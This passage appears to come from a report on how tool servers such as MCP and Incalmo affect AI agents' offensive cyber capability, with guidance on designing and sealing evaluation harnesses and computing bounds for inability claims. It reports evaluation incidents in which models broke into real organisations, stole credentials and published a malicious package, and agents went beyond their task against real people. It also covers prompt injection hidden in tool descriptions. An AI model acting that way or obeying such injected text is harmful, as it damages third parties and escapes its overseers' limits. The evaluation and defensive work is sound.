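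Ezetta and Feng tried the servers on two famous flaws from 2017. One was in Apache Struts, a framework for building websites, and led to the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. The other was the Windows flaw behind the WannaCry ransomware. Four models (GPT-4o, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each attacked two machines, one with each flaw. They identified the right flaw in 7 of the 8 cases and exploited it in 4.

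These results show that an agent with the servers can get from a first scan to a break-in, but not that the servers helped, because no model attacked the same machines without them. Many of the tools are thin wrappers, which an agent with a shell on the same computer wouldn't need. Ezetta and Feng call the comparison an initial result and don't claim that the servers work better than a shell.

The servers probably contributed little to one of the four successes. After identifying the Struts flaw, o3 wrote its own exploit and sent it with curl instead of using the Metasploit server. Most Linux machines have curl, so this attack would probably have worked from a plain shell too.

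The failures are also hard to interpret. GPT-4o failed on the Struts machine because it chose attack code for the wrong type of processor, a mistake that either a better server or a better model might have caught. In a separate demonstration, GPT-5 left out an argument that the Metasploit server required, but it received an error message and went on to break in, which it might not have done without the message.

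Ezetta and Feng don't report how many times each model attempted each attack, though they note that the agent's choices varied between runs. With only eight cases, repeating the tests could easily produce three successes or six. Both flaws were eight years old and widely documented, so the models had probably seen working exploits in training.

### Incalmo

Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) ran a much more informative experiment in *Incalmo*, comparing a toolkit directly with a shell. They built 40 simulated company networks of 22 to 50 machines. The agent had to move from machine to machine until it could steal an important file or take control of an important computer.

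In one arm, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its own shell commands, with a prompt that a security expert had helped prepare. In the other, the same model gave high-level orders to the Incalmo toolkit, which used prewritten programs to turn each order into the necessary commands. The five orders were to scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, and extract data. The toolkit also recorded every machine and password found so far, and could work out possible routes to a target.

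The model succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks with Incalmo and on 3 with the shell. Success meant reaching at least one target in at least one of five attempts, which is a generous standard for both setups. The gap remains if success is required in all five attempts, which the model managed on 28 networks with Incalmo and none with the shell.

Singer and colleagues read the logs to find out why the shell did so badly. Depending on the model and network, 47 to 90% of the agent's tasks had nothing to do with a working attack. On relevant tasks, it often got the commands wrong. Long outputs also filled its context, the text a model can process at once. In one run, one of the agent's 108 commands returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

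Incalmo doesn't use MCP. The model controls it by writing short Python functions, which can, for example, repeat an order for every machine on a list. But an MCP server could offer the same five orders, so the experiment is good evidence about servers that contain expert procedures.

It also gives some evidence about thin wrappers. Singer and colleagues removed the five orders and instead gave ten models 19 simpler actions, such as reading a file or exploiting one particular flaw. The models could still query the toolkit's records and suggested routes. None of them succeeded on any of the ten networks in this test. Having the individual steps ready-made was therefore not enough. (The models could use only those 19 actions, though, so this was a more restrictive harness than a shell with 19 extra tools.)

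The quality of the prewritten programs mattered too. When Singer and colleagues replaced all five programs with agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks they tested. When they replaced only one program, the system could still succeed, depending on which one they replaced.

The main reason for doubt is that the same researchers built the toolkit and the networks. Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledged in a summary of an earlier round that some of the tools were built with these scenarios in mind and that attacks on real networks would need new tools. The networks also had no defenders, and every attack relied on known flaws. An attacker who downloaded Incalmo and used it unchanged against a real company would therefore probably see a smaller improvement than the gap of 34 networks. A skilled attacker could adapt it, however, as the Cairn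 attackers did with their framework.

### Newer models with standard tools

Anthropic later repeated part of the experiment with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had only a command line and the standard programs in Kali Linux. Schneier on Security's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026) discussed the result in January.

Anthropic compared Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on a network modelled on the Equifax breach. With the standard tools, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine for passwords, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and gave up without scanning the target. With the Incalmo toolkit, it stole data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 got through to the databases without the toolkit by recognising the Struts flaw and writing an exploit from memory.

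This success without Incalmo was limited. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 2 of 5 attempts, and in the run that Anthropic describes, it took files from only a couple of the 48 databases. It still needed the toolkit on 5 of the 9 networks that Anthropic tested, where it could make no meaningful progress without it. A developer who had tested Sonnet 4.5 only in a shell would have had a poor basis for claiming that it could not attack networks like those five.

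Models have improved a great deal since. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, when directed to do so, could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, work the institute estimates would take human professionals days. A model this strong probably needs Incalmo less than Sonnet 4.5 did, but measuring how much less would require running it with and without the toolkit on the same networks.

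### Failures that better tools can cure

Whether tools help also depends on why the agent was failing. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of 200 failed attempts by five agents and sorted the failures into two types.

In 42% of the failures, the agent had the right idea but couldn't carry it out because it lacked a tool or some knowledge, got a command wrong, or misread the output. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but managed the attack badly. For example, it forgot a password it had already found, committed too early to one approach, or kept gathering information and never attacked.

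The mix of failures depended on the length of the attack. On web challenges that usually took one to three steps, 68% of failures were of a kind that tools could fix. On a network where the agent had to chain five to ten steps across several machines, 79% were failures of planning or memory.

Deng and colleagues then built their own agent, PentestGPT v2, and added its parts one at a time, using GPT-5.2:

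| Harness | Web challenges solved | Practice machines fully compromised (of 13) | Networked machines compromised (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With the tool layer | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With a planner as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

The tool layer added 14 points on the web challenges but did not improve results on the network. It also gained one practice machine, but that difference is no larger than the variation between trials.

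The tool layer behind the 14-point gain combined 38 tools with labelled arguments, ready-made sequences of steps, and a searchable library of documentation and attack techniques, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of wrapping programs. The documentation may account for much of it. When Deng and colleagues gave an older agent with GPT-4o the tool documentation and instructions it lacked, its score on the web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. An evaluator could put the same text in a folder on a plain-shell machine.

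The share of tool failures can greatly overstate Δ, the most that missing tools could add. The raw shell failed on 46% of the web challenges. If tools could fix 68% of those failures, the score should have risen by about 31 points, but it rose by 14. The 68% comes from other agents and mostly older models, so the two figures needn't match exactly. But a log shows only the first obstacle that stopped an agent, and an agent that gets past it may fail at the next step.

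The same method can also give too low a figure. Deng and colleagues argue that failures of planning and memory persist however good the tools are. That was true of their own tool layer, but Incalmo put much of the memory and detailed planning into the toolkit, and it had its largest effect on the kind of long attack where Deng and colleagues' tools made no difference. So a developer can't treat poor planning in the logs as proof that no tool would have helped, because some tools do part of the planning.

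Other counts depend on where researchers draw this line. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) attributes about 19.7% of failures to errors in calling tools, compared with Deng and colleagues' 42%, but it counts only faulty calls. Deng and colleagues' nearest category, missing tools and incorrect syntax, accounts for 26%.

Planning failures also come partly from the harness. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) examined VulnBot, one of the agents in Deng and colleagues' study. VulnBot declared success too early, lost track of its progress and missed clues in long outputs. It never failed for lack of time, and used an average of about 33 of its 40 permitted rounds on failed tasks. A second agent that kept better records of its progress mostly avoided these problems, and failed mainly on expert tasks that combined several flaws.

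*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) casts more doubt on the importance of planning. It compared an older agent with a modern one on deliberately vulnerable practice machines. The older agent stalled, but the modern one succeeded in every trial that counted in the comparison, so almost all the evidence about planning failures came from the older agent's weaker harness. The sample was very small, with one to three runs for each condition on the two machines that had a checklist of subtasks.

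### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

When Deng and colleagues ran five existing agents with GPT-4o, the agents scored 27% to 39% on the web challenges. With GPT-5, they scored 40% to 49%. The agents' special features mattered less with the newer model because they mostly made up for weaknesses in older models, such as a short context or poor knowledge of security tools.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) found a similar pattern in general work when it tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real MCP servers. Stronger models made fewer mistakes with the tools themselves. Among the best models, nearly two thirds of the remaining failures were cognitive, such as stopping too early or combining results badly.

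A small gain can also mean that the test was too easy. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, the modern agent compromised one practice machine in all three runs, with and without an added wiki of reference material. The wiki cut the average time from about 27 minutes to 22, but it couldn't improve the success rate, which was already 100%. It might have done so on a harder machine.

Gains don't shrink in the same way when a tool supplies something the model can't produce itself. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test on chemical simulations, access to the simulator raised five stronger models' scores by 15 to 41.5 points, and a version of Claude Opus gained the most. A weaker model lost 17 points because it used up its steps navigating the tool's output. A better model may therefore need less help with commands but benefit more from a scientific simulator or a decompiler.

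Weaker models benefit greatly from a toolkit that does the difficult work for them. Singer and colleagues ran Incalmo with ten models on ten networks, and each model succeeded on at least six. Together, small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, whereas larger models with a shell succeeded on two. The decisions that Incalmo left to the models were evidently easy enough for small ones.

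This is a problem for developers who extend an inability claim from a large model to a smaller one. The smaller model may be much worse than the large one in a shell but nearly as good with the right toolkit. If the evaluators tested the large model only in a shell, its low score doesn't establish that the smaller one is safe when a user gives it a toolkit.

All ten of those models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and none had public weights. Singer and colleagues also tried DeepSeek and Llama 3 in their earlier tests of existing systems, but neither model followed the instructions or used the shell correctly. The researchers don't report how either performed with Incalmo. An open-weight model as capable as the small commercial ones would probably gain as much from it, but the study didn't test that. This matters because the Cairn attackers used only Chinese models.

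### When added servers lower the score

Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Help or Hurdle?*, connected six commercial models to 30 sets of MCP tools and tested them on 25 existing collections of questions and programming tasks. With the tools, accuracy fell by an average of 9.5%, and the models had to read 3.25 to 236.5 times as much text.

Those tasks included school exams and short programming exercises, which the models could usually answer without looking anything up, and most of the tools were for searching. The prompts told the models to call the tools, and Song and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the models did so. The experiment therefore measures what happens when a model consults sources it may not need, which is a very different situation from that of a security agent that needs a decompiler.

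*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that MCP tools improved results when they suited the work. It tested agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Most models got more tasks right and took fewer steps when they could also use MCP tools. However, the comparison was with clicking and typing, so the gain over a command line could be much smaller.

Models don't always use the tools they have. Song and colleagues also wrote 160 requests that required outside information, such as today's weather, but didn't mention tools. On the first turn, GPT-4 called a suitable tool in only 10% of cases, Claude 4 in 38% and Llama 4 in all of them. After a follow-up message, Claude 4 reached 86%, but GPT-4 only 34%. These models are old now, but an evaluator should still check the logs before concluding that a server made no difference, because the model may never have called it.

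Models also have trouble picking the right tool from a long list. *HumanMCP* (2026) asked three small models to pick the right tool for each of 500 requests. As the list grew from 10 tools to 100, accuracy fell by about ten points, in one case from 98.4% to 88.2%. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) tested 12 models on 95 everyday tasks with a large collection of servers and found that the main bottleneck was locating the right tool.

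A small model could therefore do worse with all of HexStrike AI's modules than with a few. RE-MCP reduces this problem by listing only a few tools by default, and Incalmo does so by giving the model five commands.

An attacker can disconnect a server that worsens an agent's performance, so a low score with every available server attached doesn't support the claim that the agent lacks the capability.

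### MCP and the command line compared

Two studies from 2026 directly compared MCP with a command line, though neither involved cyberattacks. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested seven kinds of agent software with five models on a single software task. The task used a service that already had a good command-line program, so it was a fair test of whether a thin MCP wrapper adds anything.

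Neither the MCP arm nor the command-line arm was clearly cheaper. In 13 matched pairs of runs, the cost ratio between them ranged from 0.43 to 29.06, and repeated runs of the same setup varied too much for an average to be meaningful. However, runs that never completed the task accounted for 12.9% of spending in the MCP arm, compared with 2.2% in the command-line arm.

The choice of agent software mattered more. Without MCP tools, some agents cost 5 to 28 times as much as others for the same work. An evaluator who adds a server to an inefficient agent could easily end up with a worse harness than one who uses a good agent and a shell.

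The two arms were also not fully distinct, because the agent used the attached MCP tools exclusively in only 6 of the 21 runs examined. If an agent has both a shell and a server, a comparison of "MCP" with "shell" may be comparing a mixture of the two with a shell alone.

Shi, Pang and Li (2026), in *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, avoided this problem by giving the agent the same actions in both arms. The model called named tools with labelled arguments, as in MCP, in one arm and typed commands in the other. The same software carried out the actions in both arms, so only the format differed. They tested six models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments.

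Even so, the format made a large difference, though not always in the same direction. Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, scored 20.1 on the household tasks with MCP and 56.7 with commands, but did slightly better with MCP on the shopping tasks, at 64.4 against 59.5. Part of the trouble was expressing an action correctly after choosing it. In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues kept Gemini 2.5 Flash's chosen action the same and let the model correct only the wording of the call, which raised scores by up to nine points.

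*MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) suggests that shell commands might do better partly because models have seen millions of them in training, whereas they have to learn an MCP tool from its description. Those descriptions can take up 100 to 55,000 tokens. But MCP tools can return results in a fixed structure, which makes the results easier to pass reliably to another program.

The EU Code requires equivalent tool access, but a developer can't assume that a command line and a server are equivalent just because they give access to the same program. The command format nearly tripled Qwen3-14B's score on one set of tasks, so a test with only the server would have understated what the model could do on those tasks.

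Shi and colleagues' command line was much less powerful than a real shell, because the agent could type only the commands on a list and couldn't write a script or install a program. Their experiment isolates the effect of the format but leaves out most of what makes a plain shell useful.

### What the comparisons cover

The table summarises the main studies. Its last column gives the most important reason not to apply each result directly to a current model in a cyber evaluation.

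| Study | Models | Arms | Tasks | Effect | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ezetta and Feng | Four from 2024 and 2025 | MCP servers only | Two flaws from 2017 | Exploited in 4 of 8 cases | No arm without servers |
| Singer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Shell; Incalmo | 40 simulated networks | 3 → 37 networks | Same team built the toolkit and the networks |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Shell | Nine simulated networks | No meaningful progress on five | 2 of 5 attempts succeeded on the Equifax network |
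| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Shell; shell with tool layer | Web challenges, practice machines and a network | 54% → 68%; 8 → 9 of 13; 2 → 2 of 5 | Tools, procedures and documents added together |
| Song and colleagues | Six commercial models | No tools; MCP tools | Questions and programming | Accuracy down 9.5% on average | Tasks seldom needed the tools |
| *OSWorld-MCP* | Several computer-use models | Graphical interface; the same with MCP tools | Computer use | Better accuracy for most models | No command-line arm |
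| *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* | Five models in seven kinds of agent software | Command line; MCP | One software task | Cost comparison inconclusive | Agents often bypassed the MCP tools |
| Shi and colleagues | Six, mostly small | Listed commands; MCP-style calls | Three simulated environments | Direction varies | Not a full shell |

None of these studies compares how a current model performs on the same cyber tasks with a security server and with the same program in a plain shell. None of them tests HexStrike either, although attackers use it and Kali Linux distributes it.

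Reverse engineering has the same gap. *Examining the Capabilities of GhidraMCP and Claude LLM for Reverse Engineering Malware* compared analysts' usual methods with a workflow that added Claude Sonnet 4 and GhidraMCP. The research team judged the second workflow faster but recorded no times. Because only that workflow included a model, the study also doesn't show whether the server helps an agent more than running Ghidra from the command line would.

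Incalmo has not yet been tested with the strongest models of 2026, with open-weight models, or on networks with active defenders. Singer and colleagues calculated that a full comparison of nine systems, ten models and 40 networks could cost $270,000 and take 937 days of running time, but much smaller experiments would still be useful. Testing one model with and without Incalmo, with five attempts per condition on each of ten networks, would take 100 runs. At their maximum of $15 and 75 minutes per run, that comes to $1,500 and 125 hours. Newer models may cost several times as much, but a large developer could still easily afford it.

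## Adding servers to a harness and measuring the difference

The published effects of adding tool servers range from large gains to losses, so evaluators who want to know the effect on their own test have to measure it.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a new model can find security flaws in home router software. The threat model is a competent criminal. The team has 60 test tasks and 20 practice tasks, and it sets an indicative threshold in advance of half the test tasks. If the model solves that many, the developer can't claim that the model lacks the capability.

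### Choose candidates from failed runs

The team first runs the model five times on each practice task in a plain shell with Ghidra installed, and the model fails in 70 of the 100 runs. In 31 of the failures, it uses up its time restarting Ghidra and searching through long listings. In 17, it tries to run the router's code but has no emulator, a program that imitates another type of processor. In the other 22, it has what it needs but misreads the code.

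The 31 failures are a reason to add a server that keeps the analysed program loaded and can search it. The 17 failures show only that a program is missing, so the team installs an emulator on the machine for every arm of the experiment. If only the arm with servers had an emulator, nobody could tell whether the servers or the emulator had raised the score. The 22 misreadings give less reason to add a tool, though a server with expert procedure built in might still help.

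The model will never try to start a tool it doesn't know about, so failed runs won't reveal that tool. The team therefore also searches its inventory for servers that criminals are likely to use. It chooses two servers, one for Ghidra and one for the emulator, with 24 tools between them. It also keeps a longer list of servers with about 150 tools, in case the short list leaves out something useful.

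### Inspect the code and pin the version

Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 server entries from six public registries. They scanned code from four of these registries and found 833 vulnerable servers. In a typical case, the server passed text from the model straight into an operation that runs code. They checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed the problem in 37.

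Dividing 833 by 67,057 gives 1.2%, which understates the problem because the scan left out two registries and failed on some servers in the other four. Li and Gao's rates for individual registries go up to 4.4%. Their scanner also read the code without running it. Padilla tested 414 live servers and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report.

Most of these servers were probably built carelessly rather than maliciously. Li and Gao found only 18 servers with suspicious tool descriptions, and most of those were demonstrations. But a malicious server could do far more harm to an evaluation by misleading the agent or sending confidential test tasks to a stranger. When Li and Gao hid instructions in the descriptions and error messages of their own test servers, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually followed them. Newer models may follow such instructions less often.

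Evaluators can't assume their software will catch such instructions. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven MCP clients and found that five did not check tool descriptions for them. So someone on the team has to read every description, along with any code that runs commands, changes files or opens network connections.

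Some servers don't make their code available. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, 16% ran remotely and offered neither a package nor source code. A team should use such a server only for harmless tasks.

Reading the code is useful only if the same code runs in the test. The team therefore pins each server, and every package it depends on, to an exact version. Otherwise a server could change during the experiment, since one common way of starting servers can download the latest version each time. The team also records a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

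The new version might come from a different developer. Li and Gao found 516 registry entries that depended on GitHub account names somebody else could register. Packages with similar names are also easy to confuse. On NPM, Li and Gao found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In about 80% of the groups, the packages came from different developers.

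Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol* describes the security company's free wrapper, which automates part of this work. If a server's configuration changes, the wrapper blocks the server until a person approves the change. It can also quarantine suspicious responses before they reach the model. Legitimate output in a cyber evaluation may look suspicious too, so the team should check the quarantine for results the agent needed.

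### Seal the environment before the first run

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems. The runs affected three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The prompt had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to the AI testing company Irregular, had a live connection that neither company knew about.

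In four of the runs, a model took credentials from one organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the fifth, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the sixth, a model broke into one company's application but stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

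Other developers had the same problem. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini broke into three company systems during testing in May. Irregular confirmed that the breaches disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were part of one issue. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company had given a fictional target a name that turned out to match a real domain. The matching name accounts for only one of Anthropic's three incidents, but all three depended on the open connection.

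A sealed environment can fail too. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied software packages to their test environment, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Evaluators had provided that service as a controlled way to bring in tools.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chose to allow internet access so that its agents would have the same tools as an attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering how it designed the tests.

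A few clean trial runs are poor evidence that an environment is sealed. Irregular says incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a team that made 100 trial runs would have a 99% chance of seeing no incidents. A team can check the network much more reliably by trying to reach an outside address it controls, both from the agent's machine and through every tool server. Irregular also recommends checking environments again before each run, because someone may have registered a domain that matches a fictional name.

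Tool servers make it harder to seal the environment because a server may run on a different machine from the agent. If a browser server runs on an evaluator's computer, the agent can use it to reach the internet even though the agent's machine has no connection. The team should therefore run its servers inside the sealed environment and give each one only the access it needs.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary US guidance on preventing and handling such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises its technical advice, which includes using infrastructure only once and routing network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved destinations. The agencies advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often.

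### Replace live services with recorded copies

The team can record an online database's responses in advance and replay them on the sealed machine, instead of copying the database itself. A recording covers only the requests somebody thought to make, so a model that words its search differently will get nothing back. A full copy is better if its size and licence allow it.

Copies also make the comparison fairer, because a live service can change or disappear between one arm and the next. Padilla confirmed 464 live servers in one round of measurements, and 41.6% of them were gone three days later.

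A live service can also reveal the answers. If the test uses published flaws, an agent with a search tool may read a description of a flaw instead of discovering the flaw itself. This is legitimate if the threat model is a criminal who attacks routers with known flaws, because that criminal can read the same description. If the tasks are meant to represent flaws that nobody has found yet, the team should remove the description from the copy and from any reference material in the plain-shell arm.

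### Confirm that each tool works

The team should run its short trial of each server through the full harness, because a server that works alone may fail when connected to other software.

Two Ghidra servers might both offer a tool called `decompile_function`. Li and Gao found that when tools from different servers shared a name, the coding application Cursor always called the first one on its list, even when the model had chosen the other. An evaluator might then blame the wrong server, or the model, for a bad result. The harness should give every tool a unique name and log which server handled each call.

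The next check is an easy task that the model can solve only by using the tool. If the model fails, the team looks for a fault in the setup before drawing any conclusion about the model.

### Give the model documentation and practice tasks

Tool descriptions are often too short to explain how to use a tool well, so the team writes a guide with examples of good calls, typical errors and known limits, such as how long the first analysis takes. It then runs the model on the 20 practice tasks and improves the guide based on the model's mistakes.

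The model normally retains nothing from these practice runs because each one starts afresh. They help only through the changes the team makes to the prompt, the settings or the guide, such as adding a successful run to the guide as a worked example.

The plain-shell arm needs the same care. If the team spends a week writing instructions for the servers but no time on instructions for using Ghidra from the command line, it may measure the effect of the instructions rather than the servers. Once both guides are ready, the team locks all the settings and begins the 60 test tasks.

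### Run the three arms

The team runs the model in three harnesses:

1. a plain shell with Ghidra, the emulator and the usual security programs;
2. the same shell with the two selected servers;
3. the same shell with a search tool that finds and loads tools from the longer list.

The arm with the search tool guards against a bad choice of servers. The search is necessary because of the cost of long tool lists. If each tool's description and argument list take up 400 tokens, then 150 tools take

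150 × 400 = 60,000 tokens

before work begins. That is 30% of a context of 200,000 tokens. Over 100 passes through the loop, the model would process 6 million tokens of tool descriptions. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but it still takes up room that the agent needs for decompiled code.

The descriptions of the 24 tools on the selected servers take up only 9,600 tokens. With the search tool, the model starts with one 400-token description, and a search that loads five tools adds 2,000 tokens. The disadvantage is that the model can miss a useful tool if it doesn't search for the right thing.

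All three arms should use the same model and have the same limits on time and cost. A limit on steps is harder to set fairly, because one call to a server may replace ten shell commands. The simplest solution is to set the limits so high that few runs reach them and report how many do. The team should also mix runs from all three arms in random order, rather than finish one arm before starting the next, so that a slow network or a change to the model's online service affects all arms about equally.

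The experiment takes 900 runs, with five runs of each task in each arm. It would cost $13,500 at Singer and colleagues' maximum of $15 a run.

### Read the transcripts

A low score may have nothing to do with the model. The most common faults leave recognisable signs in the logs:

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejected calls | Repeated errors about missing or wrong arguments | Clarify the description or add an example |
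| Truncated output | Results that stop mid-line or always at the same length | Raise the limit, or save the full result where the agent can read it |
| Unused tools | No calls to a server in runs where it could have helped | Check that the model received the tool list, then improve the guide |
| Changed service | The same request gives different results on different days | Use a dated copy |
| Revealed answers | The solution appears in a search result | Remove it from the copy and repeat the task in every arm |
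| Faulty server | Empty results, or results that differ from those of the program itself | Repair or replace the server |
| Malicious server | Connections or file access that the task doesn't need | Stop the test, investigate and discard the affected results |

Some rejected calls are the model's fault rather than the harness's. If the error message clearly explains what was wrong and the model makes the same mistake five more times, the failure should count in the model's score.

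The comparison should include every run in each arm, whether or not the model used the tools. Comparing runs in which the model called a server with runs in which it didn't can be misleading, because a model may call the server only when it is stuck. The runs with calls would then include more of the hard tasks, and the server could look harmful even if it helps.

If the team finds a fault during the test, it should fix the fault in every affected arm and repeat all the tasks in those arms. Repeating only the failed tasks would give the model extra attempts at the tasks where another attempt can raise the score.

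### Calculate the difference

For each task, the team subtracts the success rate in the plain shell from the rate with the servers. If the model solves a task in 1 of 5 runs in the plain shell and 4 of 5 with the servers, the difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average difference over all 60 tasks is the estimated gain.

The uncertainty depends on how much the differences vary from task to task. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.35. The 95% margin of error is then

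1.96 × 0.35 / √60 ≈ 0.089,

or about 9 percentage points. If the standard deviation is the same for both comparisons, the team might get these results:

| Arm | Average success rate | Gain over plain shell | 95% range for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain shell | 31% | – | – |
| Selected servers | 43% | 12 points | 3 to 21 points |
| Tool search | 33% | 2 points | −7 to 11 points |

The 12-point gain is distinguishable from zero. The 2-point gain isn't, but that doesn't show that the search tool adds nothing, because the data are also compatible with a 10-point gain. It would be a serious mistake to report "no significant difference" and then assume that Δ, the most the tools could add, is zero. The upper end of the range, 11 points, is a much safer value.

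To reduce the margin to 5 points, the team would need

(1.96 × 0.35 / 0.05)² ≈ 188.2,

so 189 tasks, more than three times as many. Extra runs of the same 60 tasks would help less. They would give a more accurate success rate for each task, but some tasks really do benefit more from the servers than others, and repeating them doesn't remove that variation.

Using the same tasks in every arm makes the comparison much more precise. Suppose the success rates of individual tasks have a standard deviation of 0.40 in each arm. If the team had given each arm a different set of 60 tasks, the margin of error would have been about 14 points, and the team could not have distinguished the 12-point gain from zero.

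The servers also change the team's conclusion about the model. With that standard deviation of 0.40, each arm's own success rate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The plain-shell result could therefore be as high as 41%, which is below the threshold of 50%. The result with the selected servers could be as high as 53%, so the team can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

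### When the model never succeeds

Suppose instead that the model fails all 60 tasks, with one run of each. Its true success rate could still be close to 5%. If the chance of success on each independent task is *p*, the chance of failing all 60 is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. At *p* = 5%, this is 4.6%, so about one such evaluation in 22 would find no successes at all. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of 60 failures is exactly 5%:

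1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of tasks. An upper limit of 1% would take 299 tasks without a success.

An attacker with an independent 5% chance of success on each of 20 similar targets has a 64% chance of breaking into at least one.

The calculation also requires 60 independent tasks. Five runs on each of 12 tasks make 60 runs, but if the model lacks a skill that one task needs, it will probably fail that task all five times. In the worst case, the repeats add no information, and the upper limit is about 22%, the same as for 12 tasks run once each.

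### Report the best arm

A team claiming that a model lacks a capability should base that claim on the highest-scoring arm, since an attacker would choose that setup too. It should also publish the scores from the other two arms so readers can see what the servers contributed.

Picking the highest of three scores biases the result slightly upward, because the top arm may have been partly lucky. With the figures above, the bias would be about 3 points if the three arms were equally good. For an inability claim, this error is cautious because it tends to overstate what the model can do. It would be a problem if the team used the same result to advertise a server, but repeating the comparison on new tasks would fix this.

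The team does all its tuning on the 20 practice tasks. If it tuned a guide on the test tasks, the guide could end up containing hints for particular tasks, and the score would then be weak evidence about other routers.

An attacker can also switch between setups, for example by trying the shell again after the servers fail. The team can estimate the effect of switching by counting the tasks the model solved in any arm. But this count gives the model 15 attempts at each task rather than 5, so the fair comparison is with 15 attempts in the best single arm.

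Finally, the team records the setup for every run. SC Media's column compares this to the records companies keep of software updates: which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. If someone discovers three months later that the Ghidra server had been leaving out part of each long function, the team can use the record to identify which scores are wrong.

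## Judging whether an evaluation's tools were adequate

Regulators, customers and outside researchers usually can't run such an experiment themselves. They have no access to the model, only a finished report claiming that it lacks a dangerous capability. They can still judge whether the tools were adequate if the developer has disclosed enough about them.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish most of this information in system cards, long documents about a new model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, is fairly detailed about some tools. In the longest cyber tests, Astra attacked a web browser and an operating system. OpenAI ran it in the Codex harness with web access, up to 64 subagents, and "a few common vulnerability research tools such as debuggers and disassemblers". (A disassembler turns machine code into readable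 instructions, which is less help than a decompiler's output.)

OpenAI is less specific elsewhere. ExploitGym has 869 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI kept that environment offline and blocked the installation of new packages, but it lists only the files the model received, not the programs on the machine. OpenAI doesn't name any tools for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, and it doesn't mention an MCP server in the cyber section.

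The omission in SRE-Bench doesn't weaken OpenAI's conclusion about Astra, which solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts. It would matter if somebody used GPT-5.6 Sol's 68.7% on the same test to argue that the older model can't reverse-engineer certain programs.

Missing details are a bigger problem in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026), because Anthropic uses it to claim that the model can't do certain things. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, partly because Anthropic has seen no novel offensive capability from it. Anthropic also judges that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons.

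In the exercises behind the second claim, participants generally used the model with web search and what Anthropic calls "research tools", which might mean scientific databases or just a Python environment. Anthropic ran ExploitBench, one of its cyber tests, with and without the harness prompting the model to keep trying if it stopped early. This comparison measures the effect of persistence rather than the effect of tools.

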